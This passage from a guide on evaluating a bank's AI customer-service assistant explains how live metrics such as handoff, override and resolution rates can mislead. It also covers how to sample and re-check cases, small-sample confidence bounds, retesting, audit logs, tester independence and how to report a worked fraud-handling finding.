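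Making it easy to reach an employee also doesn't make it easy to get money, because the employee can refuse. The tester can check whether employees do so by submitting the unjustified test complaints, including a few long ones written by a chatbot. If employees correctly refuse them in ten minutes each, the bank has little reason to hide the complaint button. If employees pay out to end the conversation, they need clearer rules and more time. Hiding the button would only ensure that the most persistent people got the money.

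## Using live records and reaching a verdict

A staged test shows how the assistant and the staff handle cases whose right answers the tester already knows. Live records cover far more cases, including ones no tester thought of, but they don't include the right answers, so the same figure can reflect good or poor performance.

### What the usual figures can hide

Most deployers already collect some of the figures in this table.

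| Record | Innocent reading | Worrying reading | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low handoff rate | The assistant can handle most cases | It misses customers who need a person | Experts label a random sample of chats that stayed with the assistant |
| Short queue time | There are enough staff | Customers leave before anyone answers | Count the customers who wrote nothing after an employee joined |
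| Low override rate | The proposals are sound | Reviewers approve without checking | Plant errors and re-check approved proposals |
| Short review time per item | The cases are easy | Reviewers skip the evidence | Log which records they open before deciding |
| Few complaints | There are few errors | Customers can't find the form | File test complaints and sample uncontested cases |
| Few corrections | There is little to correct | Staff refuse valid claims or can't act on them | File complaints that testers know to be justified |
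| Few repeat contacts | The first answer solved the problem | Customers gave up or tried another channel | Match contacts across channels and ask some customers |
| High share closed without staff | The assistant solved the problems | Customers gave up | Have people re-examine closed chats |

A rise in overrides is just as ambiguous, because the assistant may have got worse or training may have made the reviewers more careful.

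Suppose the bank's reviewers override 20 of 2,000 proposals in a month, or 1%. Experts then re-check a random 300 of the 1,980 that the reviewers approved. If they find no mistakes, the override rate is probably low because the assistant is good at refunds. If they find nine mistakes, about 59 wrong refunds went out that month, and the reviewers caught at most about a quarter of the wrong proposals.

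*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure for AI companies' own research, the share of AI outputs with defects at each level of oversight. A bank that uses this measure should choose at random which proposals get extra checking. Otherwise, the riskiest proposals will probably get the most oversight and still have the most defects, which would make oversight look useless.

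Queue times are unreliable when customers leave without closing the chat. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, studied chat services staffed by people at 17 companies. In 3% to 70% of each company's conversations, and 22% on average, the customer wrote while waiting but wrote nothing after an employee joined. Timestamps can't show whether such a customer got her answer or had already left. At one American telecoms company, a model that analysed the text classified about half of these customers as having left. As far as Castellanos and colleagues know, all companies count them as served.

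Ratings and repeat contacts can also lead to different conclusions. In the Alibaba experiment in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, customers rated chats that the AI finished alone 0.86 points lower, on a five-point scale, than similar chats that people handled. But customers in both groups were about equally likely to come back with the same issue within seven days. The researchers think customers disliked the AI's style more than its solutions. Customers rated only 17% of all chats, and 43% of all chats led to a repeat contact, even though people handled most of the chats. A bank with a 40% repeat rate therefore can't attribute that rate to its assistant until it has compared it with the repeat rate of the service the assistant replaced.

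### Whether closed conversations were solved

The share of conversations closed without staff depends on what the software counts as closed. SparrowDesk, which sells customer service software, counts an "assumed resolution" when the customer does not reply to the AI's last message within 24 hours. The bank customer in HotNews.ro's account had been promised a provisional credit within 48 hours, but nobody opened the dispute. If a customer waited that long before complaining, a 24-hour rule would already have counted the conversation as resolved.

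The definition can also change. Another supplier, Zendesk, told customers in *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) that from 18 May its automated resolution rate would include "contained" conversations, which the AI handled without human involvement or follow-up. Previously, the rate had included only "verified" ones, where additional signals confirmed a complete and satisfactory outcome. If 40% of a bank's conversations were verified and another 25% were contained, the rate would rise to 65% with no change in service. Zendesk warned that rates might rise, and its dashboard shows the two types separately. But it is also recalculating up to two years of past figures, so a manager who compares the new dashboard with an old printed report could mistake the change in definition for an improvement in service.

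People have to read a random sample of the bank's closed chats to find out what closure means there. Two experts read each chat alongside the customer's account and any contact in the following 30 days. The experts need the account because the chat alone can't show whether the assistant filed the dispute it promised. They mark each problem as solved, properly refused, unsolved or unclear, and the bank contacts the customers in the unclear cases.

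Suppose a new prompt raises the share of chats closed without staff from 70% to 80%. The bank has 10,000 chats a month, and experts read 300 closed chats from before the change and 300 from after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chats closed without staff | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| Unsolved in the sample of 300 | 15 (5%) | 60 (20%) |
| Estimated unsolved chats in the month | 350 | 1,600 |
| Estimated chats properly dealt with | 6,650 | 6,400 |

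The headline figure improved by ten percentage points, but the assistant probably handled no more chats properly than before. The samples are too small to show that the number of properly handled chats fell. The number of unsolved chats rose sharply, from a plausible range of about 210 to 570 before the change to about 1,270 to 1,990 after it.

The sample has to be random because neither ratings nor an AI model can reliably find the failures. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) examined 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform, of which customers had rated only 5.55%. A language model that estimated satisfaction from the text found 31% of the conversations that customers had rated 3 or lower. One customer politely thanked the agent for help with a refund, then gave the lowest rating. Potteiger's firm runs the platform that did the labelling, so it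 had little reason to understate the model's performance. A bank could use such a model to find extra cases to read, but not to replace the random sample.

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) combined several of these records in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. Their company, T-Tech, randomly assigned customers with questions about its referral programme to an older scripted bot or a new AI agent. The agent raised the share of conversations closed without staff from 63.3% to 80.8%, while repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. This suggests that most of the extra closures were solved problems, although customers who gave up would not have made contact again either. The gap in repeat contacts narrowed from 5.2 percentage points at 48 hours to 2.9 at five days, so some customers may have returned later.

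Trained assessors also reviewed 722 randomly chosen segments of the agent's conversations without knowing which system had produced them. An error counted only if at least three of five assessors chose the same category. They found critical errors in 0.7% of segments, well below the company's 5% limit. That limit would be far too loose for a bank's fraud reports. Also, T-Tech's agent could only look up information, so its mistakes could not move money.

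### What small samples allow

If the assistant passes 60 staged fraud reports out of 60, its true failure rate could still be nearly 5%. An assistant that failed 5% of the time would get through 60 independent trials without a failure about 4.6% of the time, so the tester can only just rule that rate out at 95% confidence. The general formula for the highest failure rate compatible with n trials and no failures is:

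p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence requires about 92,000 prompts, which few deployers could test by hand. IMDA's Starter Kit wrongly states that roughly 10,000 are enough. With that many, the chance of seeing even one failure would be only about 63%. For severe harms, a bank needs safeguards that still work when the assistant fails, because testing can't show that failures are rare enough.

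Small samples also make improvements hard to detect. The reviewer who caught 24 of 40 planted errors has a true catch rate of about 45% to 74%. If she catches 30 of 40 after training, her new range is about 60% to 86%. The ranges overlap, and the difference could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 60% to 75%, the bank would need about 150 planted errors before training and 150 after. The practical way to reach that number is to pool several reviewers' results, as long as the tester also looks at each reviewer's result.

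These ranges come from the Wilson method, which many statistics packages include. The more familiar method relies on a normal approximation, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. After 60 successes out of 60, the familiar method gives a range from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the test proved the assistant never fails.

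One trial per case is not enough either, because the assistant may answer the same message differently each time. A handoff that works 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of working in all of eight independent attempts (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). If the bank runs each staged report only once, it could easily miss a fault that customers will encounter every week.

Repeating each report also shows what kind of fault the bank's assistant has. Suppose the tester sends ten reports eight times each and 72 of the 80 attempts succeed. If the eight failures are scattered over several reports, the assistant is unreliable in general, but if they all come from one report, it fails on that wording every time. In either case, the tester shouldn't count the 80 attempts as 80 separate cases when calculating the range, because she has tested only ten ways of reporting fraud.

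### When to test again

A result applies to the assistant, staff and customers that the bank had during the test. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change to the application, such as a new model or system prompt, and running a smaller set at regular intervals. Its list of occasions for retesting also includes user feedback but not changes in staffing, which matter just as much for oversight. Different changes call for different tests:

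- **A new model version:** repeat the handoff tests and plant new errors for the reviewers, because a new model may make mistakes they have never seen.
- **A new prompt:** repeat the handoff tests and check that approvals and limits still work.
- **Fewer staff, longer shifts or a new team:** repeat the seeded-error test, measure queue times and rehearse a stop. The conversation tests can wait if the assistant itself is the same.
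- **A new customer group:** write new cases and file new test complaints. If the bank starts serving small businesses, for example, their disputes may involve employees who share a card.

The bank should also retest when a live figure changes sharply without explanation, and should decide beforehand how large a change will trigger a retest. A supplier might update a model without telling the bank, and a sudden fall in handoffs might be the first sign. Running a small set of test cases each week also helps, but it will reliably detect only large faults. As the table shows, if all 20 test reports succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

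### Logs that let someone reconstruct a decision

Months after a reviewer approved a refund, somebody who wasn't there should be able to work out what she saw and why she approved it. For each decision, the log needs to include:

- the versions of the model, its instructions and the fee schedule at the time
- the proposal as it appeared on the screen, and the instruction that the payment system received
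- the records she opened, and the times at which she opened the case and decided
- her decision, her reason, and a code that identifies her and her level of authority
- what happened next, including the payment, the message to the customer and any complaint or reversal

The log should include a copy of the fee schedule as it stood when the decision was made, because a link will lead to the new fees once the schedule changes. To test the log, the tester picks ten old decisions at random and asks an employee from another department to explain each one using only the log. If the employee can't determine whether the reviewer saw the customer's messages, the bank won't know whether a bad decision was due to a careless reviewer or a badly designed screen.

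The bank should keep these logs for longer than the maximum of 13 months a customer has to report an unauthorised payment, since handling the complaint takes more time. Nobody who works on the assistant should be able to edit an entry. Staff can correct a mistake by adding a new entry that refers to the old one. Because the logs contain customers' conversations and evidence about employees' performance, the bank also needs to limit and record who reads them.

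A log that meets the final European standard on logging may not show who approved a refund. The current draft, prEN 18229-1, covers storage, protection and events that help deployers monitor a system, but its table of contents has an entry for the people involved in review only under remote biometric identification.

### Who tests, and who sees the results

A tester who reports to the assistant's manager has a reason to choose easy cases, and an outside firm may be lenient because it wants the bank to hire it again. Independence depends more on what the tester controls than on who employs her. She should draw the samples herself, read the logs directly and report to someone who doesn't benefit if the assistant passes, such as the bank's risk committee. The bank should set its thresholds and record the date before she starts. T-Tech's assessors were employees, but they didn't know which system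 they were judging, which removed one source of bias.

Testers' competence also matters. The AI Verify Foundation reports that participants in the Singapore pilot asked for testers to be accredited and for standards that would lead two testers to the same outcome on the same system. A bank can check for such agreement on a small scale by having two testers independently judge the same 50 closed chats. If they often disagree, the bank needs clearer definitions before it relies on either result.

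Outsiders cannot check a deployer's claim if they see only the figure it chose to publish. In 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 customer service job cuts, saying that an AI tool had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI*. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that calls were increasing, that the bank was offering overtime and that it refused to be open about call volumes. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* reports that the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that declaring the jobs redundant was an error. Publishing the call volumes could have settled whether calls were falling or rising, which the reversal does not.

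The bank could reasonably publish what it tested and when, the number of trials and failures, the plausible ranges, any thresholds it changed, and the paths it did not test. It should keep the exact wording of staged fraud reports, the planted errors and the amounts that trigger checks confidential, because thieves could use them and reviewers could learn them. It should also keep customers' chats and individual reviewers' scores private. An auditor or regulator can still see the confidential material. Chan and colleagues suggest limited sharing of this kind for sensitive measures, but warn that organisations with strong detection rates might publish selectively. Deciding what to publish before the results arrive makes selective publication harder.

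### A finding on the bank's assistant

In the staged test of fraud reports, 39 of the 40 reports led to a fraud case and one led to instructions for changing a PIN. The tester might write up the finding like this, with invented details.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The assistant can mistake a fraud report for a question about PINs when the customer names someone she knows |
| Evidence | One of 40 staged reports created no fraud case. The tester sent the same message eight more times, and it failed six times. Three of 12 new messages about relatives or former partners also failed. The next day's check did not find the original chat. A search of three months of live chats found two real customers with the same problem |
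| Severity | High: the card keeps working, nobody investigates, and the person taking the money may be a danger to the customer |
| Confidence | High that the fault exists, since the chat log and the fraud team's queue agree. Low about how common it is: one failure in 40 is compatible with a rate of about 0.4% to 13%, and real customers may word their reports differently |
| Remedy | Today: send every chat about missing money to the fraud team, and contact the two customers to block their cards and correct their accounts. Within two weeks: correct the trigger, and have the analyst read a random sample of chats each day as well as searching |
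| Retest condition | Before lifting the temporary rule, run the original 40 reports and 20 new ones eight times each, with no failures. Repeat after any change to the model, its instructions or the trigger |

Confidence has two parts, whether a fault exists and how often it occurs, because a single failure can prove the first without showing the second. Even if all 60 reports passed a retest, the true failure rate could still be nearly 5%, so the daily check has to stay.

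The bank made fraud reports a hard gate because a high average can hide serious failures. The assistant therefore fails on this path, despite a result of 39 out of 40 and even if it is more accurate than the version it replaced. Suppose the old version made 30 small errors in 1,000 chats, each costing a customer €5. Over the same number of chats, the new version makes ten small errors and misses one fraud report, after which a thief spends another €2,400. Accuracy rises from 97.0% to 98.9%, but the customers' losses rise from €150 to €2,450. IMDA similarly warns that 99% accuracy can hide critical failures in the remaining 1%.

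The bank can give each path a separate verdict, so the failure doesn't have to shut down the whole assistant. The assistant can keep answering questions about fees while the temporary rule sends possible fraud cases to people.

Some paths will have no verdict. Suppose the tester couldn't stage a complaint from a shop because the shop's payment provider refused to take part. The report should list that path as "not tested", give the reason, and name the manager who accepts the risk and the date by which someone will try again. The bank's written procedure for shops would be only grade 1 evidence, so until someone tests the path, the bank doesn't know whether a shop that wrongly loses a payment can get it back. If 18 of the bank's 20 paths passed and nobody tested the other two, the report should give the result as 18 out of 20, not 100%.
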